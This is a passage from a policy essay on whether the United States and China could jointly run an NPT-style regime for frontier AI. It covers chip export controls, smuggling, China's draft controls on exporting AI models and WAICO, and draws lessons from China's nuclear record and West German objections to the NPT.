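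On 8 September, Bessent rejected a pause because "the Chinese won't pause", but later that month Trump complained that China wanted to halt American progress. Washington would see a pause as unsafe if China refused it and suspect a trick if China showed interest. To change this, an offer from Beijing would have to include inspections or some other substantial concession.

Dodge and Hochberg (2026) turn that suspicion into a general argument against negotiation in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*. They describe China as a revisionist power, one that wants to overturn the existing international order. They think it favours AI arms control because it plans to cheat while American law makes American companies comply, and because slowing everyone else would help it catch up. They would have the United States deny China advanced chips without asking for its consent.

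China's nuclear record fits this argument poorly, since China has refused limits rather than signing them and cheating. Dodge and Hochberg's point about law is stronger. An American company that broke a treaty limit would risk lawsuits, leaks and congressional hearings, while a Chinese company acting with its government's approval would risk very little at home. Monitoring could reduce this difference, but they think AI is nearly impossible to monitor.

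Brundage and Werner (2025) make the opposite case in *America First Meets Safety First*. They think China will get powerful AI whatever Washington does, and that export controls only delay this. They want the United States to keep competing with China but reassure its leaders that American AI isn't meant to remove them from power, since frightened leaders might neglect safety or even start a war. They also thought Trump's taste for deals made an agreement more likely than most people assumed. The 2026 summits partly support this view.

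This is a good argument for tacit recognition, but it doesn't show that China should have equal limits. Brundage and Werner warn that a frightened China could build a data centre of 5 or 10 gigawatts much faster than the United States. But China doesn't have nearly enough chips to fill one that size.

### What Congress could block

Congress can do little to stop dialogue, but it can make talks awkward. Since 2011 it has barred NASA from spending money on direct cooperation with China without special clearance, and it could put a similar condition on AI talks.

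Formal status is much easier to block. A treaty needs the support of two-thirds of the senators voting, so 34 could defeat it in a full Senate. The president could instead ask for an ordinary law, as Nixon did for the Interim Agreement. That needs a majority in each house. A 1961 law requires one or the other before the United States commits to limiting its armaments. It isn't clear whether a general-purpose AI model would count as an armament, and a president who wanted to avoid a vote would presumably say it doesn't.

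A cap on American companies' training runs would probably need new legislation too. In June 2026 the government used export controls to cut off foreign access to two Anthropic models without a vote in Congress, but restricting who may use a model is different from limiting the size of the models a company may train. Congress could also take away much of what Washington can offer China. Some members want tighter limits on chip sales and on who can use American technology in other countries' data centres. If those limits became law, a president couldn't easily promise China more chips in return for restraint.

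American politicians who support slowing AI may not accept China as an equal holder. Yassamin Ansari, a House Democrat, called in November for a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence. A legislator could want both and still object to a treaty that gave China a veto. Senator Mark Kelly's two bills on human responsibility in military AI, which Congress hasn't passed, would bind American forces whatever China did.

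A president can grant tacit recognition without Congress, and a successor can withdraw it just as easily. Formal status would be only slightly safer for China. George W. Bush withdrew the United States from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 with six months' notice and no Senate vote.

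## Can China help run the regime while the United States restricts its chips?

Controlling advanced chips is probably the best way for two countries with frontier AI to keep it from everyone else. The United States already restricts these chips, but mainly to hold back China, whose help it would need to run the regime.

The superpowers didn't have this problem with nuclear fuel, because the Soviet Union made its own and Washington couldn't ration it.

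### From the 2022 rule to rented computing

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China on 7 October 2022. The first rule covered chips that exceeded thresholds for both computing power and the speed at which they exchange data with other chips (600 gigabytes a second). Nvidia responded by selling Chinese customers versions that computed as fast as the originals but exchanged data more slowly.

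BIS closed this gap a year later in its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). The revised controls drop communication speed as a criterion and use total processing performance (TPP), a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. The main threshold is 4,800, and an H100 scores about 15,800. Lower thresholds cover smaller chips with high performance for their area.

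In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, BIS extended the controls to most of the world with its "AI diffusion" rule. *Navigating New US AI Controls* (2025), a guide by the law firm Hughes Hubbard & Reed, compares the rule to wartime rationing. Eighteen countries could buy chips almost freely, while China, Russia, Iran and others under American arms embargoes could buy none. Countries in between, such as India, Israel, Poland and the United Arab Emirates, got quotas. According to Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025), each quota was 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. A country could double its quota by aligning with American chip controls, but it could not join the top group.

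This was probably the closest any government has come to a chip-based nonproliferation regime. The quotas wouldn't have stopped a country from reaching the 2023 frontier, because 50,000 H100s running at 40% of their peak speed could match GPT-4's training compute in about 12 days. But a country's three-year quota was about 4% of what Colossus 2, a single American site, now holds.

The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it wouldn't enforce the diffusion rule, and in January 2026 it loosened the controls on China too. BIS had previously denied applications to sell advanced chips to China by default. Under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), it reviews applications case by case for chips below 21,000 TPP, such as Nvidia's H200. China and Macau together may receive no more than half as many units of a product as American customers do,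 a laboratory in the United States has to test every shipment, and buyers have to screen anyone who uses the chips remotely.

Chinese companies could also rent chips in other countries. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains that the 2023 rule banned exports "for an entity" based in China but didn't explicitly mention rented computing. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand soon became some of the largest importers of AI chips. BIS now claims the 2023 rule banned such rentals all along, but companies have already built data centres for them.

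On 16 November 2026 BIS released a rule on rented computing. As National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains, suppliers now need a licence if they know that a data centre anywhere will provide more than 12 million TPP to a company based in China or another embargoed country. Data centres that already do so have 90 days to get a licence. The new rule also formally abolishes the diffusion rule and requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer is an American company that files monthly reports.

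The limit of 12 million TPP is equivalent to about 750 H100s. At 40% of their peak speed, these chips would take over two years to match GPT-4's training compute, so a Chinese developer can't train a frontier model within the limit. Chinese companies can still rent chips inside the United States, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (2026). Washington could more easily cut off their access to chips there.

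BIS says the Treasury and the National Security Council directed the writing of the rule, so Treasury Secretary Bessent is both negotiating AI cooperation with China and tightening the controls.

### What China buys, makes and smuggles

Beijing has turned down many of the chips Washington offered. After visiting China in May 2026, Trump said Xi hadn't agreed to purchases of Nvidia's H200 because Xi wanted to build up Chinese chipmakers, according to UDN's *輝達重返大陸AI晶片市場 賣出頭一批H200占資料中心營收不到1%*. H200 sales to China in the three months to July were less than 1% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue. Lianhe Zaobao's *英伟达披露过去一个季度向中国出售少量H200晶片* attributes the low sales to objections from Chinese regulators. In August, ByteDance and Tencent reportedly got approval for about 10,000 chips each.

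Sales then rose to $2.4 billion in the three months to 25 October, including other licensed chips of the same generation. That was only about 2% of the $107.6 billion in data-centre revenue that Nvidia (2026) reported. By 17 November the company had stopped shipping these chips to China, without explaining why. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) adds that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting permission to enter the mainland.

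The count of 600,000 chips is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's sales. If the $2.4 billion had paid for all of them, each would have cost $4,000, whereas H100s cost about $25,000 in some recent smuggling cases. Either most of the chips in Hong Kong were unsold or the count is too high. If the count is right, China was keeping out nearly as much computing power as smugglers had brought in by the end of 2025.

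Huawei can't yet replace the chips the United States restricts. It aimed to make about 750,000 of its Ascend 950PR chips in 2026 and expected $12 billion in revenue from AI chips, up from $7.5 billion the year before, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026). SMIC, which manufactures Huawei's chips, gets far fewer working chips from each wafer than TSMC does. David Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, cites an Institute for Progress estimate that Huawei's 2026 output would be only 1–2% of American output by computing capacity. Chinese developers such as DeepSeek still train mostly on Nvidia chips and increasingly use domestic ones to run the finished models.

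Smuggling has filled part of the gap. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates the total at 660,000 H100-equivalents. Indictments and press investigations point to nearly 300,000. The largest case is an indictment accusing employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of chips. Epoch AI adjusted this figure of nearly 300,000 for false allegations and undetected smuggling. A separate estimate, based on the number of sellers in China and how much each sells, gave a similar total. The weakest assumption is the detection rate, which Epoch AI puts at around 25%, with a range of 10% to 80%.

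Rented computing may matter more in future. Before the November rule, the Institute for Progress forecast that nearly a third of China's advanced compute would come from data centres abroad by the end of 2027, and another 7% from smuggling. If BIS enforces the rule strictly, China could lose more compute than if all smuggling stopped. But ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates the total only to within an order of magnitude, so all these shares are rough.

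### Minerals in return

China also uses export controls against the United States. In December 2024 it banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States in response to new US chip controls. It added controls on seven rare earths in April 2025 and broadened them that October. According to The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026), China produces 99% of the world's low-purity gallium, and its controls helped force Washington to back down in the 2025 trade war.

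Trump and Xi agreed to a truce in South Korea in late October 2025. China suspended its mineral ban, and the United States suspended for one year a rule that extended its restrictions to affiliates of blacklisted companies (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025). The Business Times describes a tacit bargain in which China kept exporting minerals while Washington held off on new technology restrictions. American officials complained that rare-earth magnets were arriving too slowly.

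In Beijing's view, the November rule broke that bargain. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*. A week later, the ministry extended the suspension of the mineral ban by two months, to 27 January 2027. VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) notes that China's general licensing requirements and its ban on exports to American military users remain in force.

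The truce shows that both governments will trade their controls. But they have traded them for relief from each other's controls and tariffs, and only for months at a time, while an AI agreement would have to last for years.

### Leverage or containment?

The controls could help bring about an agreement because China wants them lifted. Dexter Roberts of the Atlantic Council told Bloomberg that export controls upset Beijing more than almost anything except perhaps Taiwan. An American president who wanted Chinese inspections or a limit on training could therefore offer to lift them in return.

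Leverage also depends on China continuing to use American technology. Carnegie Endowment (2026) points out that leaving rented computing unregulated lets Washington see what Chinese companies are doing and gives it something to withdraw later. The November rule uses up some of that leverage. Kyle Chan told Congress that China is responding to the controls by trying to build nearly every major part of its chip supply chain at home. Brian Wong of the University of Hong Kong says China aims to be independent of the United States within two to three years. That timeline looks optimistic given Huawei's output, but American leverage will shrink as China gets closer to independence.

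Chinese officials see the controls as an attempt to hold China back. A foreign ministry spokesman called the November rule "economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction", according to Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips*. American documents partly support him. BIS wrote that its conditions for selling H200s were meant to keep the buyer's country from exceeding the United States in advanced computing. BIS cited national security, but a rule designed to keep China behind is hard to present as a neutral safeguard against dangerous AI.

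If Washington values its lead for its own sake, it won't trade away the chip controls for any concession Beijing would make. Bessent said in November that the H200 would remain the best chip China could buy, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The controls would give Washington leverage if it named the limits on AI it wanted in exchange for relaxing them, but so far it has attached only commercial and security conditions to its licences.

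### An NPT for chips

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes turning the export controls into a Secure Chips Agreement. Its members would promise to sell large quantities of the most advanced AI chips only to countries that an international AI agency had found to be following its safety and security rules. This promise copies the NPT's rule on nuclear exports.

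The agreement needs only a few states to start, because the main companies in the chip supply chain are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Other countries could join by regulating frontier AI at home, tracking their chips and accepting the agency's monitoring. In return, they could keep buying advanced chips. Countries that refused would lose access to new chips until they complied, and their existing chips would soon become outdated.

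Belfield would introduce the system in four stages:

1. Give every advanced chip an identity and record its owners in a registry, which could start with reports from just six companies.
2. Make each owner responsible for the chip until the next takes over, with random audits.
3. Build in security features. A chip could prove roughly where it is by how quickly it answers a signal, or stop working without a regularly renewed digital permit.
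4. Withhold chips from countries outside the agreement.

Unlike the NPT, the Secure Chips Agreement has no formal list of holders, and the same rules would apply to every member. The states that make the chips would still be privileged, because they could cut off everyone else's supply. Belfield expects complaints about hierarchy and names Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates as large buyers that might resent the limits.

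Belfield thinks the agency would probably consist of American allies and exclude China, because of general hostility between China and the United States, Chinese objections to the chip controls and Western fears of espionage. But China could eventually gain access to chips if it gave verifiable assurances. That would be better for China than a ban with no stated conditions for lifting it, but China would still be applying for access under rules its rivals had written and would not help run the regime.

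When Belfield wrote in 2024, most assessments found chip smuggling fairly insignificant. Epoch AI's estimate suggests this is no longer true. A registry would help, but it would have to cover chips already smuggled.

### When China sells chips too

A country that can't buy American chips might turn to Huawei. In May 2025 BIS warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips anywhere in the world "risks violating" American export rules, as Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* reports. China's commerce ministry accused Washington of depriving other countries of the right to develop advanced chips and AI, and threatened legal action against anyone who helped carry out the American measures (Shine's *China calls US attempt to ban Chinese chips 'unilateral bullying and protectionism'*). A data-centre company could therefore break American rules by using Huawei's chips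 or Chinese law by refusing them.

Malaysia has considered using Huawei chips for a $494 million government AI project despite a US warning. This would be the first known case of a foreign government officially choosing Chinese AI chips over American ones, according to the Business Times' *Malaysia eyes Huawei chips for AI project despite US warning*. Huawei has also bid to build a data centre for Egypt, which led Washington to prepare a rival bid. The company is interested in Latin America too, according to *Huawei considering deploying Ascend AI chips in Latin America, cloud chief says* (Patrick, 2026).

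These exports are small, with Huawei supplying limited volumes to a few countries. In September 2026 its rotating chairman, Eric Xu, said the company couldn't meet demand even in China and had no plans for full-scale expansion abroad, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*. A third state probably couldn't get enough Ascend chips for a frontier training run in 2026.

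Even so, a second supplier can weaken the American position before it sells much. Egypt got Washington's attention just by having another bidder. If the United States threatened to withhold chips from a country that broke an AI agreement, that country could ask Huawei for an offer, and Washington might soften its terms to keep the customer. The American threat would get weaker as Chinese production grew. SMIC aims to raise its output of advanced wafers fivefold in two years, to 100,000 a month.

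### Possible settlements

The United States could exempt China, as a holder, from the chip controls and keep them for third states. It would then lose much of its lead in compute, and American developers would have to compete with Chinese ones for scarce chips. Members of Congress would probably resist, since they have proposed several bills to tighten the controls, including the Chip Security Act and the Remote Access Security Act. China would also have to stop its companies from reselling American chips to third states, and its law doesn't currently forbid selling even smuggled chips at home. Beijing has limited its purchases of H200s, so it might value an exemption more as recognition than as a supply of chips.

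Washington could instead trade chips for verified limits on Chinese training. Including the 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong would add about 30% to the compute China had at the end of 2025. The United States could release them in instalments, each after a successful inspection, so that neither side risked much at once. Chinese chipmakers would lose customers, and American developers would face stronger competition.

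China has already declined chips that came without limits, so it has little reason to accept limits in return for the same chips. Washington would have to offer better ones. Beijing would also worry about depending on American chips. In 2025 the United States blocked sales of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for China, and allowed them again about three months later. Belfield's digital permits would let Washington switch off chips after a breach, and that power would make the permits hard for Beijing to accept.

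The easiest option is for the United States to keep its chip controls and run the regime without China, since this needs neither Chinese consent nor a Senate vote. China would lose access to the best chips, and third states would have to follow American rules or rely on a much weaker supplier. This could work for a few years while Huawei is short of capacity. But China would not be bound by the regime, so it could still train models and publish their weights, and third states could run those models on chips they already own.

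The most promising settlement is for each side to police its own supply chain. The United States would control chips made with its allies' technology, China would control Huawei's exports, and both would demand the same conditions from buyers, as the superpowers did with nuclear fuel. Washington wouldn't have to sell China anything, although it would probably have to withdraw its warning against Ascend chips. Third states could no longer avoid one supplier's conditions by buying from the other, and Huawei would lose future customers.

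China would still need a reason to agree, since it backs Huawei's efforts to sell Chinese technology abroad and would not get better chips in return. A looser rule on rented computing might be enough to persuade it. Each government would also have to turn down friendly countries, and smuggling into China would remain a source of conflict. But Beijing would give up little by limiting exports in 2026, when Huawei has few chips to sell abroad, and much more once SMIC could supply both China and foreign customers.

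## Does China want to be a recognised holder or to speak for the excluded?

If China policed its own chip and model exports alongside the United States, it would help run the kind of exclusive arrangement it has campaigned against since 2023. In its official documents, China promises every country a right to develop AI. Yet in 2026 it opened an AI dialogue with the United States alone and drafted export controls on its own best models.

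### What China has promised other countries

The *Global AI Governance Initiative*, issued by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs in October 2023, states that all countries should have "equal rights to develop and use AI", whatever their size, strength or social system. China also opposed "exclusive groups" that obstruct other countries' AI development, called for sharing AI on open-source terms, and supported discussions on a governing institution within the United Nations framework.

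Taken literally, this rules out a nonproliferation-style agreement, but one passage could support some restrictions. China wanted countries to work together against the misuse of AI by terrorists and organised criminals, which could justify limiting who receives a model. Using that passage to justify telling Brazil not to build one would be much harder.

In July 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution on helping developing countries build AI capacity. It passed by consensus, with American support, and wasn't binding. A year later China published a Global AI Governance Action Plan, which again gave the UN a central role. The plan encouraged open-source communities but also called for safety guidelines for them.

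Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) at the same time and warned of an emerging AI "monopoly", according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China*. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed WAICO's founding agreement in Shanghai. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) lists Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia, Kazakhstan and Laos among the signatories, and The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* adds Brazil. By 12 August WAICO had 38 founders, none from the G7 or the European Union.

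China's legislature had approved the agreement by 10 November, before any other founder's, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026). WAICO has since held its first summit in Beijing, but it isn't clear whether the agreement is formally in force. Klerk.ru, a Russian accounting site, gives 26 November as the date it entered into force, but that may only be when Russia's own decree took effect.

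WAICO's rules look egalitarian. Anna Sytnik, a Russian analyst, writes in Kommersant that each member has one vote on the council, which seeks consensus but can decide by a two-thirds majority. If all 38 founders ratify, 26 of them could outvote China, whereas China would have a veto under the MIRI draft.

But China risks little by giving up a veto in WAICO. The organisation deals only with civilian AI, and members settle disputes by consultation, without binding arbitration. Nothing Sytnik describes would let the council limit what Chinese companies train. She also points out that equal votes don't guarantee an equal part in preparing decisions. The headquarters are in Shanghai, and the agreement doesn't cap the share of the budget that one donor can provide.

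The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, told the Shanghai conference that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies". His Chinese hosts presumably heard this as a criticism of the United States, but it would apply at least as well to an agreement that recognised only two holders.

### What China would gain as a holder

China has never asked for a privileged position in AI, but it has several reasons to want one, the clearest of which is the risk of misuse. The security company CrowdStrike said in October that hackers had used a DeepSeek model to attack organisations in 14 countries. Chinese networks are exposed to such attacks too.

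Beijing also wants to keep control of its own industry. In December 2025 Meta agreed to buy Manus, a Chinese start-up that had moved to Singapore, and the Chinese government had the deal reversed. Companies must now register with the commerce ministry before a listed technology passes to a foreign owner. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) predicts that the final rules would require an export licence for such a sale.

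China might also want to keep frontier AI from capable neighbours such as Japan, India and South Korea. China has not said this publicly, so the motive is an inference, mostly from its nuclear policy. Helping Laos or Kazakhstan to use AI wouldn't create a rival, so it is weak evidence of how China would treat a neighbour that could become one.

The last reason is rank. China accepted a bilateral AI dialogue in September 2026, two months after founding WAICO, an organisation open to every state. The Business Times' *The real purpose of Waico, China's AI club* describes the dialogue as a pragmatic attempt to put guardrails around the technology war. This is probably right, and a government can discuss shared dangers with its main rival without wanting to rule jointly with it. But China did not insist on holding the talks through the UN or WAICO, though it could have.

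### Open weights and the October draft

The two roles conflict most over open-weight models. Chinese developers have given up revenue by publishing their weights, but have won users and trust worldwide. An agreement under which third states had to abstain would probably have to stop this practice.

In July, Reuters reported that China's commerce ministry had spent a month in talks with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about restricting foreign access to their best models, according to The News International's *China may restrict access to its most advanced AI models*. Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?* adds that the limits might apply only to future models.

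Later that month Xi called for open source and sharing, and some observers considered the question settled. In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) disagrees, noting that Xi's next point was about keeping AI secure and controllable. Chinese leaders habitually insist on both development and security without saying which comes first.

On 16 October China's commerce ministry (2026) proposed adding 23 AI technologies to its list of controlled exports, and took comments until 15 November. Exports of six, including AI that generates malicious code, would be banned, and exports of the other 17 would need a licence, according to the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal. The proposal was still a draft in mid-November, but the duty to register certain exports in advance took effect immediately.

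The weights and other core technology of a large model would need a licence if the model used at least 10^26 FLOP of training compute, has at least 2 trillion parameters, or ranks in the global top ten on some measure of performance, use or safety. According to ChinaTalk, no released Chinese model had reached the compute threshold by 20 October, and the largest had used about a fifth as much. Four had passed 2 trillion parameters, and the top-ten test is vague enough to cover many more.

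What matters for other countries is how they get the model. The table follows the ministry's answers to reporters.

| What a Chinese company does with a restricted model | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|
| Sells access over the internet | No export licence |
| Publishes the weights | Automatic licence |
| Runs the model on its own cloud abroad | Automatic licence possible |
| Installs the model locally for a customer abroad | Ordinary licence |

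The draft would exempt technology that is already public, so it doesn't stop open-weight releases. Its ordinary licence would mainly affect models whose weights the developer has kept private. But even an automatic licence requires the developer to apply, and the ministry could later make approval less automatic. Thorbecke takes much the same view in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*, arguing that Beijing is making clear it can shut off the supply, although it isn't doing so.

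The ministry gave the reasons a recognised holder would give. According to Xinhua's Chinese-language report, its spokesman warned that non-state actors might get hold of dangerous AI, and said China wanted to work with all countries against the risks of AI *kuosan* and loss of control. *Kuosan*, the word used in the Chinese name of the NPT, can mean either diffusion or proliferation. In July Xi had warned against "overstretching" national security in AI, a criticism aimed at Washington. Three months later the ministry cited national security and the practice of other major economies. Its compute threshold is the one President Biden used in a 2023 order and again in the diffusion rule.

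The ministry also promised to make exports easier when WAICO members need them for capacity-building. This resembles the NPT's offer of peaceful nuclear technology to states that join. It gives countries a reason to belong to China's organisation, since Beijing can withhold the easier exports from those that don't.

Companies have already become more cautious. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Tencent and Moonshot reduced the offensive cyber abilities of their latest models before release, and that Alibaba released its newest flagship Qwen model without the weights. Alibaba's decision is weak evidence of government pressure, because the company had already kept a top model closed in the spring, apparently for business reasons. Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 in August after security reviews.

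So far, China has moved towards controlling the most dangerous AI abilities and monitoring the rest. That would fit a narrow agreement with Washington against terrorists and criminals. An agreement to keep frontier AI from other states would require much stricter controls, since the draft lets Chinese companies sell those states access to the best models and, for now, publish the weights.

### How China behaved once it was inside the NPT

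China faced a similar choice in the nuclear regime. It denounced the treaties of the 1960s as a superpower monopoly, then joined the NPT in 1992 as a recognised nuclear-weapon state. We would expect China to have used its new position to weaken the privilege that came with that status if it had objected on principle, and to have started defending the privilege if its complaints had been a bargaining position.

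China was at first a careless member of the nonproliferation regime. In the mid-1990s a Chinese state company sold Pakistan about 5,000 ring magnets for uranium enrichment centrifuges at a plant closed to international inspectors. After American protests, China promised in May 1996 not to help such facilities again. In 1997 it also promised Washington not to start new nuclear projects with Iran, and it dropped a planned uranium conversion plant there. The United States then brought into force a nuclear cooperation agreement the two countries had signed in 1985. China's 1997 promise on Iran is the best example of it giving up a customer in return for better treatment by Washington.

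China joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 2004. Pakistan doesn't meet the group's condition of full inspections, but China went on to build several more reactors there, claiming that an earlier agreement covered at least the first of them. Other members doubted this claim but couldn't stop the construction. When India applied to join the group in 2016, China objected that India hadn't signed the NPT, although Pakistan hadn't signed it either.

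This looks more like rivalry with India than commitment to a rule. China still acted like a recognised holder, because it used a treaty it had once called a fraud to deny status to a capable neighbour. In an AI agreement, China would probably be strict with India or Japan and seek exceptions for one or two friendly states.

China never stopped speaking for the states without the bomb, though. In 1995 it promised never to use nuclear weapons against them under any conditions, a promise that none of the other four recognised nuclear-weapon states has matched. That same year, it tested a bomb three days after the conference that made the NPT permanent. When the General Assembly voted in 2016 on whether to negotiate the treaty that now bans nuclear weapons for its members, China abstained, while the United States, Russia, Britain and France voted against. Two years later, China joined the other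 four in rejecting the treaty.

### Principle, bargaining or both?

China may sincerely believe in equal rights to AI. Its developers have given away models that American companies would have sold, and it founded WAICO without asking for a veto. But the open releases began as the developers' own strategy, and China risks little by giving everyone a vote in a body that can't restrict anyone. The nuclear record also counts against this reading, since China has defended the NPT's unequal treatment of states whenever India sought higher status.

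Alternatively, the language of equality may be a bargaining position that China would drop if Washington offered it a recognised place. The 1997 deal over Iran fits this explanation well. But China stayed outside the NPT for 24 years while such a place was open to it, and it kept using the language of equality after it joined. In Shenzhen in November, Xi was still calling for the destruction of all nuclear weapons.

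Judging by the record, China is probably doing both, for different audiences. It talks to Washington about shared dangers as one of two leading powers, and tells developing countries that it wants to prevent what Xi, quoted by DW, called "new historical injustices". The two roles usually don't conflict, since neither a dialogue on AI incidents nor a licence that the ministry grants automatically takes anything away from Brazil or Indonesia.

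Almost any Chinese behaviour would fit this explanation, which is a weakness, but it does make one useful prediction. China should be more willing to be a holder in practice than to be named as one, so it would prefer parallel export rules, each justified by safety, to a treaty that names two privileged states. Under the NPT it could share the embarrassment of being named with four other states, but in an AI agreement it would share it only with the United States, and China's partners in WAICO would be among the states giving something up. At the Beijing summit, an Iranian official asked for "fair, non-discriminatory, and affordable access" to AI models and computing power, according to Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics*.

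The final export rules will be an early but weak test of which role China wants. If the ministry stopped approving open-weight releases automatically, it might be protecting China's security, its companies' profits or its rank. Continued automatic approval might just mean that no Chinese model was dangerous enough to restrict yet.

A better test would be whether China would help a WAICO member train its own frontier model. The 2023 Initiative promised a right to develop AI as well as to use it. Suppose Indonesia asked for the chips, training methods and engineers to build a model that Beijing couldn't switch off. If China helped, even though this would create a new competitor, that would be strong evidence that it was acting on principle. If it offered only access to Chinese models, it would be acting as a holder, whatever it said at the UN. Huawei's chip shortage gives Beijing a legitimate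 reason to refuse for now, so the test will be more informative once Huawei has chips to spare.

The other two readings can't be told apart unless Washington offers China a recognised place. If China had only been bargaining for that place, its objections to monopoly should fade soon after it accepted. If China were playing to two audiences, it would accept the place and keep objecting.

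## Would allies accept the rival's privileged status?

Most American allies could probably live with an American monopoly on frontier AI. They would have access to the models and American protection, and few expect Washington to use the technology against them. But under an agreement that reserved frontier AI for the US and China, Japan, for example, would have to give it up and also accept that China, the country it fears most, is entitled to keep it.

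China would have frontier AI with or without the agreement. But Japan would lose the option of building its own and could no longer argue that China's is illegitimate. In return, Japan's neighbours would abstain too, and the United States and China might become less dangerous to each other. Whether this is a good trade for Japan depends mostly on how much it trusts Washington, which would have just made a deal with Japan's adversary.

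### What West Germans disliked about the NPT

West Germany promised its Western allies in 1954 not to make nuclear weapons, but in 1967 many West Germans objected to making much the same promise to Moscow. *Reasons for West German Opposition to the Non-Proliferation Treaty* (Hughes, 1967), a State Department intelligence memorandum, reports their argument that accepting limits from allies was quite different from accepting them from a traditional enemy.

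The public complaints were often technical. Foreign Minister Willy Brandt, who favoured the treaty in principle, worried that it would widen the technological gap between nuclear and non-nuclear countries. Others feared that inspectors from communist countries would steal industrial secrets. Hughes thought the deeper causes were an old fear that the superpowers would make a deal behind West Germany's back, and revulsion at ranking permanently below Britain and France.

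Franz Josef Strauß, the finance minister and leader of the Bavarian conservatives, was the fiercest opponent. Strauß (1967), in *Letter, Minister Franz J. Strauß to Chancellor Kurt G. Kiesinger*, warned that the treaty would leave Germany at the mercy of a "super-cartel of the world powers". He also described an alleged American threat to withhold enriched nuclear fuel as blackmail. Elsewhere he called the treaty a "super-Yalta", after the 1945 conference where the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union discussed Europe's future. Konrad Adenauer, the former chancellor, compared it to the Morgenthau Plan, a wartime American proposal to strip Germany of its heavy industry.

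Some critics predicted that the treaty would dissolve NATO, because the superpowers would have more and more in common and the allies less and less. They were wrong, since NATO outlasted the Soviet Union, but the United States kept around 200,000 soldiers in West Germany to make its commitment believable.

None of the treaty's West German critics openly proposed building a bomb. But an American briefing paper for Adenauer's funeral, the National Security Archive's *The Non-Proliferation Treaty and Germany* (1967), traced their objections to a reluctance to give up the option permanently without progress on German reunification. The option gave West Germany leverage in bargaining with Moscow even if it never built a bomb. A French or Japanese government might also see its own AI developers as a source of leverage.

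### What Bonn asked for

The State Department's *Telegram 14146 From the Embassy in Germany to the Department of State* reproduces a list of requests that West Germany sent Washington in autumn 1969. Secretary of State William Rogers explained in *Memorandum From Secretary of State Rogers to President Nixon* that West Germany's greatest fear was that it might lose the American nuclear guarantee when it could no longer build its own deterrent. The table lists West Germany's main concerns alongside possible equivalents in AI.

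| Concern | Response | AI equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| The American guarantee might lapse | Washington reaffirmed it on signing day, and Bonn declared itself free to protect its supreme interests | A right to resume development if access ends |
| Loss of civilian technology | Article IV, plus a German declaration that suspicion alone couldn't justify blocking research or trade | Guaranteed access to the holders' models |
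| Intrusive foreign inspectors | Western Europe's own nuclear agency, EURATOM, kept its inspectors, and the IAEA checked their work | Inspectors from allied countries |
| Unfair competition | Washington and London promised to accept inspections of their civilian plants | Inspection of the holders' commercial data centres |
| No European nuclear force | Washington said a federated Europe could inherit British or French weapons | None, unless Britain or France became a holder |
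| Little say in the rules | Bonn asked for American support for a permanent seat on the IAEA's board | A seat on the body that sets the limits |

The European option is the hardest to copy. In answers to its allies, published by the National Security Archive, the United States allowed for a future United States of Europe with nuclear weapons because Britain and France already had them. If only the United States and China held frontier AI, a united Europe would have no member whose status it could inherit. But Germany would no longer rank below Britain and France, a disparity that bothered it greatly in 1967, so it might accept a two-holder agreement more easily than they would.

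Washington also told its allies that the treaty didn't restrict joint nuclear planning, but it couldn't get Moscow to say so publicly. West Germany's disarmament commissioner described the vague wording as "a quite conscious dissent" between the superpowers. Strauß passed on a warning that Moscow might later claim NATO's nuclear arrangements broke the treaty. In April 2015 Russia accused the United States and its allies of violating Article I (Ifri 2017). An ally joining an AI agreement should therefore want China's written consent to anything it depends on, such as running American models in its own data centres.

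### Why it signed in 1969 and ratified in 1975

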